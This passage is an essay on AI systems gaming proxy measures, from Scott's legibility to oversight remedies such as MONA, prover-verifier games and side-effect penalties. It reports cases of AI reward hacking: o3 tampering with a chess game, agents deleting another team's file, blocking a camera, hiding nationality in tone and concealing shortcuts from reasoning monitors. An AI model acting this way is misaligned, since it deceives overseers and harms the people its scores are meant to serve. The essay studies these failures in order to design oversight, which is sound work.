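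### Looking for a case of reshaping

In most of these results, the agents gamed tests by breaking rules, using forbidden help or trying to mislead a scorer. Only a few observations come close to reshaping, which would have produced an accurate record but no real benefit.

- **The shared storage.** The figure for free space was accurate after the agent in Gray Swan's test deleted another team's file. If the point was to give people more room to work, the other team was worse off, and it might have to recreate the file and fill the space again. This is probably the best match, but it is one run in an artificial scenario.
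- **The chess game.** Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts a test by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 had to beat a far stronger chess program. It never won normally, and in 88 percent of runs it tampered with the game instead. Altering the position on a board might count as reshaping the game. But a computer's board is only a stored record of where the pieces are, so the same act is also false reporting.
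- **The easier target.** Some of the ExploitGym agents tried to replace the software they were supposed to break into with a version that was easier to break into. This is close to the definition of reshaping, because they wanted to change the task itself. METR never saw them succeed. The plan also depended on the scorer not noticing the swap, so the record would have been misleading.

Reports from ordinary users don't show whether AI agents change their surroundings to score better. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, none of them verified. Software labelled 2.4 percent of the complaints as faked measurements, 1.2 percent as tampering with tests, and 17.2 percent as destructive actions. But an agent can delete a file through carelessness, with no score to gain. The collection has no category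 for changing surroundings to make a good score easier to get, so any such cases could be among the 1,555 reports labelled "other misalignment" or spread through the rest.

There is no well-documented case of an AI reshaping a real workplace or community to improve its score. Simulated recommenders have done something very similar, but nobody has run a field study to test whether real ones do. For agents, the lack of cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because many tests, including the coding ones, end after a single task. The ExploitGym agents had several days and shared some infrastructure, and they did try to change their targets.

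The usual definitions of cheating would miss many cases in which an AI changes its surroundings to score better. AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes beyond the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. If an AI with authority over care plans prescribed bed rest for all thirty patients, it would be doing neither.

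## Whether AI that reads detail still needs a simplified world

The officials Scott describes simplified the places they governed partly because their clerks couldn't have handled all the local detail. AI may remove that reason. Suppose nurses on the thirty-bed ward write a note on every patient in each of three daily shifts, or 630 notes a week. At two minutes a note, a manager would need 21 hours to read them, so the hospital counts falls instead. An AI can read all the notes in minutes and detect that a man who used to walk to the day room has stopped getting up.

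Organisations use standard categories to reduce the amount they have to read, but also to compare cases that differ, for instance when deciding which of two wards needs another nurse. The categories also help them justify their decisions to patients, courts or taxpayers. AI clearly reduces the work of reading, but it is much less clear that it makes comparing cases or justifying decisions easier.

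### The scrutable state

The most detailed argument for optimism is about American government. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) begins in 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways. Judges and legislators couldn't tell whether a freight rate was reasonable or assess the experts' reasoning, so courts came to check instead whether the commission had followed fair procedures and had evidence on record.

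Caputo thinks this happened again with the New Deal and with environmental regulation. Each time, government took on more technical work, and its overseers moved further from judging the substance of that work to checking procedure. During deliberations over a 1984 air pollution case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

Procedure is also a proxy, because a judge can check that a record is complete more easily than that the science is sound. Agencies therefore put their effort into the record. For example, the Environmental Protection Agency's latest revision of its limit on fine particles in the air took three years and changed one number. The agency had to process 700,000 public comments, and it published a 200-page preamble.

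Caputo wants a more "scrutable" state, one whose actions outsiders can understand and trace to whoever is responsible. He describes this as roughly the inverse of Scott's legibility, since here the public is trying to see the state. He expects AI to help in different ways with different decisions:

| Kind of decision | Example | What Caputo expects of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Routine rulings on individuals | Disability benefits | Match facts to criteria, flag unusual cases, explain each refusal |
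| Technical rules | Air quality limits | Make long scientific records cheaper to compile and question |
| Choices between values | Drug safety against access to drugs | Set out the trade-offs and leave the choice to people |

A citizen could ask a chatbot how a proposed rule would affect her and get help framing an objection. The agency could have AI group the 700,000 comments by the issues they raise. A congressional aide could ask how a rule's estimated benefits would change if the agency had put a different value on a life. Caputo also hopes, more speculatively, that researchers will learn to verify an AI's aims and reasoning, so that courts can review substance again.

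His plan would also add some paperwork. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, test results and versions, and would go through a new legal process whenever an update in effect changed the rule the system applies. Caputo accepts that the plan fails unless the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. A simpler test is to compare the cost with the number of claims decided. If an audit costs $1 million and the system decides 100,000 claims a year, oversight costs $10 a claim, falling to $1 at a million claims. But if the agency replaces its model ten times that year and has to repeat the audit each time, the cost rises back to $10 a claim.

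### Taking in what forms leave out

Other researchers hope that AI will let institutions understand people's circumstances without standard forms. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) borrow the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's distinction between thin and thick description. A thin description of a family's move might give the price of the new house, while a thick one would explain what the home means to the family. Large institutions have relied on thin descriptions because only trained people could write and interpret thick ones, and there were never enough trained people. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models can now do part of this work, with human experts checking samples.

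Even some critics accept that the old reason for simplifying has weakened. Fourcade and Gordon (2020), in *Learning Like a State*, write that it is "no longer necessary to flatten society to make it legible". The planners of Brasília laid out streets for the most traffic they expected and put homes, shops and leisure in separate zones. Sidewalk Labs, a Google affiliate, proposed a district on Toronto's waterfront where sensors would let a street switch between bicycles, pedestrians and vehicles as needed. The company dropped the project, so nobody knows how well this would have worked.

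AI may still be unable to capture some local practical knowledge. *Seeing Like a State* called such knowledge metis, and *Metis AI* (2026) divides it into two kinds. AI can gradually absorb the operational kind, such as familiarity with the quirks of a particular computer system. The other kind, "constitutive metis", is lost when it is formalised. One example might be an understanding between a nurse and a patient that he can skip his walk on a bad day. If the nurse has to record it for an AI that scores the ward, it becomes an exception that somebody may audit, and the nurse and patient may start to treat it differently.

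### Categories drawn from data

Fourcade and Gordon think categories remain even when a state stops imposing them in advance. Machine learning finds its own categories in the data, and people's lives still have to fit them. Farrell and Fourcade's *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* likewise calls machine learning "an engine of classification", as bureaucracy was before it.

Gaps in the data also matter, however well a machine reads what is there. Italian tax officials experimented with an "income meter" that compared people's recorded spending with the income they declared. It could catch a shopkeeper who hid cash income, but it was useless against a billionaire with offshore trusts, who was unlikely to spend more than he declared.

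Fourcade and Gordon also expect officials to become less accountable, because they can blame a system that nobody understands. When Idaho cut the Medicaid benefits of a group of disabled people, it took four years and a class action with 4,000 plaintiffs to find the cause, a series of gross mistakes in an ordinary spreadsheet. The case involved no AI, but officials had still been able to use a calculation to avoid accountability. Current language models can at least give reasons in plain English, which the systems of 2020 mostly couldn't. But Caputo warns that those reasons may not be the ones that decided a given case.

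*Seeing Like a Data Structure* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2024) is more about how people adapt their lives to software. Some restaurants have named themselves "Thai Food Near Me" to come up in map searches. Songwriters put catchy choruses near the beginning to suit Spotify's algorithms, and podcasters mispronounce words on purpose because listeners' corrections count as engagement. Raghavan and Schneier also worry that AI makes the world "legible to someone or something else" while the person in charge understands it less.

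Better reading would solve only some of these problems. If a map app could find good Thai restaurants under any name, owners would have no reason to choose a silly one. But the podcasters would keep trying to attract comments as long as the platform rewarded them, because its software already counts comments correctly. Raghavan and Schneier also see some promise in AI. They would like tools that let people deal with large institutions in ordinary language and handle the bureaucracy for them.

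### China's Health Code

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese cities used a phone app called Health Code, which had far more data about each person than Scott's officials had but still sorted everyone into three colours. It rated a person's risk of infection using personal details, symptoms, travel history and test results. People with a green code could enter shops, offices and housing estates, and guards at the entrances were supposed to stop anyone with yellow or red.

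*Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021) describes how this worked in practice, using 38 interviews from the spring of 2020. A community worker had to put up iron fences round an old estate with open sides, because a checkpoint is no use if people can walk in anywhere. Residents kept breaking the fence or jumping over it. Officials there simplified a place to suit an algorithm because they needed a way to enforce the result, not because they had trouble reading detail. Cameras that recognised each resident might make the fence unnecessary, though the residents might not feel any freer.

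The app made mistakes, and staff often had to deal with them. When it crashed, some guards let people sign in on paper, while others turned everyone away. The community worker's office could issue paper certificates to elderly people who couldn't use the app. Guards also waved through people they knew. These fixes depended on who was at the gate. One woman's grandmother used her certificate to leave her estate, then found that the subway accepted only Health Code.

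Local discretion could also make things worse. A retired teacher drove from Harbin to Qingdao to see his children. His code was green in both cities, but neighbours noticed his number plate and reported him, and five officials came to tell him to quarantine for two weeks. He had to ask the city's disease control centre to confirm his status. A standard category gave him something to appeal to when local people were suspicious of outsiders.

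Systems that read more detail would have helped some people. A law student with a chronic sore throat and cough lied on the symptom questionnaire because she doubted that the algorithm could tell her condition from COVID-19. A system that could read her medical history might have told the two apart, if she had trusted it with her records.

Officials also misused the colours. In Zhengzhou, according to Thornton, the authorities removed a deputy secretary of a city committee from his post and disciplined four others for changing residents' codes without any medical reason. The supposedly automatic system also needed a lot of human labour. *Red, Yellow, Green* (Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen, 2023) mentions one Chinese project that had recruited more than 16,000 "community data workers" to produce and sift information about residents, and the number rose greatly during the pandemic.

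Liu's interviewees were young, averaging 29 years old, and all but one had a green code at the time, so the study offers little evidence about people whom the app shut out for long. It also predates AI that reads free text well. But Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, cite similar evidence from the United States, a study of a tool that scores families for risk when someone reports suspected child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Used alone, the algorithm would have produced a 20 percent disparity between Black and white children in the share of reports passed on for investigation. Caseworkers who looked at each case as a whole reduced it to 9 percent.

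### Comparing unlike cases

Suppose 100 patients are waiting for ten places in a rehabilitation unit. An AI could read every file in full and compare all 4,950 pairs of patients without anyone filling in a form. It might put Ann ahead of Bill because she lives alone, Bill ahead of Carol because he is weaker, and Carol ahead of Ann because she has waited longer. Each judgement is reasonable, but no ranking is consistent with all three judgements.

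To rank patients consistently, the hospital has to decide how much weight to give living alone, weakness and waiting, and apply the same weights to everyone. Those weights are a standard scale, even if the AI works out each patient's score from free text. The AI removes the need for a form, but the hospital has still decided which differences between patients matter.

Kommers and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem. Social scientists turn descriptions into numbers by writing a coding scheme, which might rate signs of rage in a social media post from 0 to 3. Kommers and colleagues suggest that AI could write a new scheme for each situation. A scheme written for one hospital would suit its details, but if two hospitals used different schemes for "recovering well", nobody could tell from the scores which one did better. Kommers and colleagues also warn that a system could be presented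 as free of standardisation when it has only made the standardisation "harder to discern".

### Justifying a decision to someone else

Caputo gives an example of a letter an AI might write to someone whose disability claim has failed. It explains that her medical evidence didn't show that she was unable to do "sedentary work", names jobs she could still do, and tells her what evidence an appeal would need. The letter is personal, but it relies on a category that applies to every claimant. She can ask her doctor to address whether she can do sedentary work, and a judge can check whether the agency treated other people the same way. A letter saying only that an AI had read her whole file and found her fit to work on balance might reflect more of her circumstances but give her much less to challenge.

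*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that government agencies in general should keep their main categories stable, and publish a guide when they change them, so that people can recognise and anticipate how officials will treat them. Categories that shifted with every new batch of data would make that difficult, however accurate they were.

Stable categories can also keep out the objections that matter most. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". They examined 22 documents on three public uses of technology, including the Allegheny tool. The county reported holding six meetings to seek the community's views, but families whose data went into the tool don't appear as participants in any of the documents. Some affected families objected that the tool treated poverty as a sign of risk to children. The official records had a place for questions about data and accuracy but not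 for this objection.

Pandey and Saxena chose their cases to show different versions of the trap, and a gap in the records doesn't prove that officials never considered the objection. Still, lack of time to read can't have been the main obstacle, since six meetings don't produce much text. Residents had more influence in Oakland, California, where the city council must consider a privacy commission's recommendation before it approves surveillance technology. That commission might benefit from AI, because its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to help them gather information. But an AI couldn't have read the documents that, according to a lawsuit, the police and the city attorney's office failed to hand over.

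### What would tell the two cases apart

If organisations simplify mainly because reading is expensive, those that adopt capable AI will probably drop required fields, accept more free text and allow more variety in how people live and work. If they simplify more to compare cases and justify decisions, they will probably keep their standard forms or add new ones.

Researchers would learn more from following cases that fit none of a form's boxes than from counting forms. A nurse may describe a fall aloud and let an AI fill in the same form as before, so the number of forms stays the same although most of the work of completing them has gone. Following the unusual cases would show whether people get different decisions once AI reads their files, and a benefits office could test this with a few hundred old applications. To study the wider question of simplifying the world, researchers could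 check whether hospitals that adopt AI let their wards' routines become more varied or make them more alike.

Nobody seems to have published such a study, and the figures from 2025 and 2026 are indirect evidence. Caputo reports that US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". The inventory shows how widely agencies have adopted AI, but not what happened to their forms.

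There are more signs of people adding structure than removing it. Some of it is for the people who oversee AI, such as the inventory and Caputo's proposed dossiers. Some is for the AI itself, such as the rules OpenAI's engineers added to their code repository even though their agents could read all of it. *RADAR* (2026) asks four AI models about 20 government services and scores the answers for qualities such as specificity and whether a reader can verify them. Governments that want better scores might likewise rewrite their guidance to suit the models. Clearer guidance would probably help human readers too, and governments wouldn't have to make the services themselves more uniform.

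## Whether better oversight removes the pressure or moves it

A hospital that discovers its AI has been keeping patients in bed will probably start scoring how much they walk. That might solve the problem, or the AI might find another way to score well at the patients' expense. Researchers have also proposed changes to how AI systems present their work and how developers train them. Many of these changes would make false reports easier to catch, but fewer would stop an AI from keeping patients in bed.

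### Governing the measures

When a benchmark stops working, overseers usually replace it with a harder one. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that the replacement will fail too, so regulators and auditors should keep checking the measures themselves. Independent reviewers would regularly check whether each measure still measures what people chose it to measure. Overseers would use several measures that constrain one another, without merging them into a single score. Every major benchmark would expire on a set date unless someone showed that it still worked.

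Their example of the problem in industry is Volkswagen. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that the company's engineers had written software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. The instruments accurately measured emissions during the test, but the car's emissions on the road were different. A second instrument on the same test bench would not have revealed the difference.

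Testing after release is less developed than testing before it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers six kinds of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Gasser and colleagues' summary of the report says that people who monitor systems in use still lack validated methods and even common terms. NIST (2026) lists basic open questions, such as how often to monitor and how to combine automatic checks with human ones. A ward AI that kept patients in bed could run without faults, resist hackers and comply with every rule. Human-factors monitoring might catch the problem if someone asked the nurses how their work had changed.

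Gasser and colleagues make a proposal but do not test it. Their nearest working example is a US rule for AI medical devices, which requires companies to file a plan in advance for how a device will change in use and how they will validate each change. The rule deals more with changes to the device than with whether the tests are still meaningful. Gasser and colleagues also claim that all measures decay under enough pressure, which seems too strong. English hospitals gamed their waiting-time targets in several ways, but shorter waits were still worth having.

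### Does each new measure add something to reshape?

The obvious objection to using more measures is that the AI will find a way around each one. Suppose the hospital starts measuring the total hours patients spend on their feet, and later also the number of patients who walk every day.

| What the AI does | Falls a week | Total hours on feet | Patients who walk daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 8 | 400 | 30 |
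| Keeps half the patients in bed | 4 | 200 | 15 |
| Has only the 20 fittest walk | 4 | 400 | 20 |
| Better care | 4 | 400 | 30 |

Overseers can tell better care from bed rest if they count the total hours patients walk as well as the number of falls. The AI could still reach 400 hours by having the 20 fittest patients walk 20 hours a week each while the ten frailest stay in bed. If fit patients fall once in every 100 hours, the ward again has four falls. Overseers could detect this by also counting the patients who walk daily, but the AI could then have each frail patient take three steps beside the bed every morning.

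So the objection is partly right. But getting ten frail patients up for three steps also takes nurses' time, and in the earlier example better care took 60 extra nurse-hours a week. Once gaming the score takes more than that, better care becomes the less time-consuming way to score well, even if the hospital doesn't measure everything.

Which measures oversight adds matters more than how many. Counting broken hips as well as falls would not discourage bed rest, because patients in bed have fewer of both. Counting the hours patients spend on their feet would help, because those hours drop when the AI takes its easiest shortcut and keeps patients in bed. Gasser and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for automated hiring, with one measure of how well the system picks suitable candidates and another of whether it selects equally from different groups. If a system improves one by sacrificing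 the other, the measures will show it, though someone still has to decide how much of each is enough.

Adding measures also means monitoring people more. To count the hours patients spend on their feet, the hospital might fit every patient with a motion sensor, much as people in Christiano's 2021 story kept adding cameras. This would make the ward easier for the hospital to monitor, whether or not patients like it.

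An expiry date limits how long the AI can exploit a bad measure. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can keep gaining if they revise the score often enough, and an expiry date forces them to consider revising it. But the reviewers need independent evidence of how patients are recovering, or they will renew a fall count that looks better every year. A yearly review would also come too late for patients who lose their strength within weeks. Each time the hospital retires a measure, it becomes harder to tell whether the ward is improving over the years.

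### Work that is easier to check

Instead of adding measures, overseers could demand work that is easier for people to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, it solved each problem in several ways and its solutions became long and mostly unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

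The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model that writes solutions, the prover, and a much smaller one that judges them, the verifier. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. Train the prover in two roles. In its helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
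3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and repeat.

The sneaky role matters because it gives the verifier practice on errors that look right. When the prover had no roles and only tried to convince the verifier, people didn't get significantly better at judging its solutions, although design flaws in that part of the study make the result uncertain.

Over several rounds of the full game, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, even though only a small model had judged them in training. By the end, people found these solutions as easy to check as the original model's, and more of them were correct. But the prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only on right answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

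The method also depended on the verifier's size. It worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and solutions were hard to follow. A verifier as large as the prover didn't get harder to fool from round to round, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes.

Some of the legibility tax may come from using one model both to solve a problem and to make the solution easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a system in which one model solves the problem and a separate translator rewrites the solution so that it is easier to check. Solutions became easier to check without becoming less accurate, but the researchers have not yet measured how much this helps people.

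These games protect against wrong answers in mathematics, where there is an answer key and a model can't reshape a problem to make its answer easier to find. Care plans have no answer key, and a model can recommend changes to how patients live. The claim that patients on the ward will fall less often if they stay in bed is correct, convincing and easy to check, so the game would not discourage bed rest. It might even encourage it, since the case for letting one unsteady man walk is much harder to set out.

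### Judging the reasoning as well as the result

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer could read this reasoning and penalize any sign that the model is taking a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent.

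Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also states that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26 percent during training. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose in line with the signs, to 126 by the end. The number it took silently would have risen from 11 to 46. An overseer who judged the model by how often it wrote about shortcuts would have seen an improvement, even though the number of hidden shortcuts had quadrupled.

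This was one small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model. In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop, though the comparison doesn't show that it also caused the rise in shortcuts. Still, like false reporting, the penalty changed the record without stopping the behaviour. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

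Leaving the reasoning alone doesn't guarantee that it is honest. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models trained with a penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour learned to cheat while writing reasoning about how to solve the problem properly. Baum (2026) argues more generally, in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, that a better monitor helps but doesn't remove the pressure, because training still rewards violations the monitor misses.

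Overseers can learn a lot from reasoning that they read but don't score. If the ward AI wrote that having fewer patients walking would lower the fall count, a reviewer would know exactly what to look for. But the AI might just as well write that bed rest reduces the risk of falls, which is true and which doctors also say. The reviewer would then have to think of bed rest's effect on the patients' muscles without any prompting.

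### Penalties for side effects

Developers can also discourage an AI from changing things that aren't part of its task. They do this by subtracting a penalty for side effects:

adjusted score = score − λ × (amount of change compared with doing nothing)

λ (lambda) sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the ward AI earns one point for each fall it prevents, and the penalty is λ points for each hour of change in the time patients spend walking. Bed rest prevents four falls and removes 200 hours of walking. With λ at 0.01, it scores 4 − 2, or 2 points. Better care prevents four falls without changing walking time, so it scores 4. With λ at 0.03, bed rest scores −2, which is worse than doing nothing.

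Unlike most remedies, this one directly targets reshaping. In this example, though, the hospital had to know that walking mattered, and it could then have scored walking instead. Researchers have therefore looked for penalties that don't need a list of what to protect. In 2020 Alexander Turner and colleagues penalised an agent for changing how well it could pursue another, randomly generated goal. The hope is that an agent which preserves its own ability to do other things will also leave people free to do them. They tested the penalty in a computer game where agents easily wreck patterns that have nothing to do with their task. The agent with the penalty still completed its tasks and did less damage.

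A hospital ward is harder to protect this way than a game. If the penalty treats all changes alike, it would penalise the AI as heavily for a programme that raised walking from 400 hours to 600 as for one that cut it to 200. The penalty's effect also depends on what counts as "doing nothing". If the patients have already spent a month in bed when the hospital introduces the penalty, helping them up counts as a change, so the penalty would discourage it. If the comparison is instead a ward where nobody writes care plans, much of the AI's intended work would count as a side effect.

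### Approval by overseers who understand the plan

Instead of penalising change in general, an overseer can judge each step before anyone knows how it turns out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to train AI systems on such judgements. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a step if it leads to reward at any later point, so a system can learn long plans that no human follows. MONA leaves out the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's opinion:

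ordinary training: reward for this step + rewards for later steps

MONA: reward for this step + overseer's approval of where it leads

The system can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

One of the experiments is a small case of reshaping. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. For a problem about recognising prime numbers, for example, it could test only primes, and a program that always answered "yes" would pass. The tests were correct and the code passed them, so no record was false, but the code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA and the same rewards,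 the model scored lower on the measured reward and higher on the held-back tests.

In another experiment, a simulated agent earned a point for each of two blocks it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the task as soon as it detected one in the hole. Ordinary training with a long enough horizon taught the agent to obstruct the camera's view with one block, then push both into the hole for two points. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one block and stopped.

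In the remaining experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject them based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on nationality through its tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and with concern for an English one. The decisions of the model trained with MONA didn't depend on nationality.

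These are small, artificial settings. In the programming experiment, the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve. But the results show that developers can prevent some reshaping without being able to detect it.

The protection weakens if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of a model make the decision and used the outcome as approval for the rewritten text. The model rewriting the text went back to hiding nationality in the text's tone. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on what happens when the AI carries it out.

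MONA's main limitation matters a great deal on the ward. Like moving learners between environments, MONA removes the reward for setting up a later gain, but bed rest lowers the fall count the same day, so only the approval could discourage it. Suppose bed rest prevents one fall today, worth 1 point, and a geriatrician marks the plan −3 because she expects the patients to weaken. The total is −2, so training steers the AI away from bed rest. If the hospital replaced her with a forecast of next month's falls, the forecast would probably favour bed rest. The paper describes a similar danger with prediction markets, where traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and so encourage the trick.

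The AI would also gain from making its plans look good to the geriatrician, and she would reject some good plans because she couldn't see why they would work. Farquhar and colleagues compare such plans to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An AI trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In January 2025 they thought MONA's benefits didn't justify this drawback for the systems of the time, whose mistakes people could still detect and correct. Agents have become much more capable since then.

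### Checks the AI can't prepare for

A geriatrician can be wrong about a plan, so the hospital still needs to check what happened to the patients. An unannounced visit to recount the falls would achieve little, because the count is correct. The hospital has to look at something the AI has never been scored on, such as whether former patients can walk to the shops. Researchers caught Volkswagen in roughly this way, by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board.

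Such a check can take little work. In the earlier example, 20 of 30 patients recovered well on ordinary wards, compared with 12 of 30 on wards where everyone stayed in bed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, the hospital would need to follow up about 50 patients from each kind of ward. One person could do that by phone in a few days if most of them answered.

If the hospital also trains the next AI on such answers, they become another score for the AI to raise, as Christiano warned Ngo. The AI might learn, for instance, to tell patients at discharge that walking to the end of the street counts as walking to the shops.

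AI systems may also anticipate hidden checks. In reasoning published by OpenAI, a model facing an impossible coding task considers whether hidden tests might run after it submits its answer, and whether they would catch what it was doing. The ExploitGym agents went much further, trying to satisfy a check that METR found no sign of. So keeping checks secret can shift a system's effort to guessing what the overseer will look for.

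That isn't always bad. If the ward AI can't tell whether the next call will be about walking or bedsores, it has a reason to look after both. But the hospital has to keep changing its questions, and both the AI and the hospital may overlook what matters most to a particular patient.

### The judgement of the people affected

Patients and their families can object to harms that nobody thought to measure. Gasser and colleagues want affected communities to help review AI systems, and want reviewers to ask who is being harmed and who has the standing to say so. The families in Allegheny County show why the second question matters, since official records had nowhere to enter their main objection.

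Because the ward AI can reshape its own patients' opinions, the hospital should also ask relatives, physiotherapists and former patients, whom the AI has less chance to influence. If the hospital scores the AI on the number of complaints, the AI gains from discouraging them. The hospital could instead have a doctor examine the care plans in person whenever two families raise the same concern. Complaints would then start an investigation without affecting the AI's score, although an AI that could lose its authority over the plans might still do better if nobody complained.

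Patients and nurses can limit reshaping more directly if they can refuse what the AI recommends. Suppose a patient may get up when he likes, and any nurse may help him without asking the AI. The AI can then recommend bed rest but can't impose it, even if the hospital has chosen a bad score for judging the AI. Some patients will fall as a result, and a confused patient may not be able to judge the risk. Nurses who expect blame for every fall, like those King and colleagues interviewed, may also keep patients in bed even when the rules let them get up.
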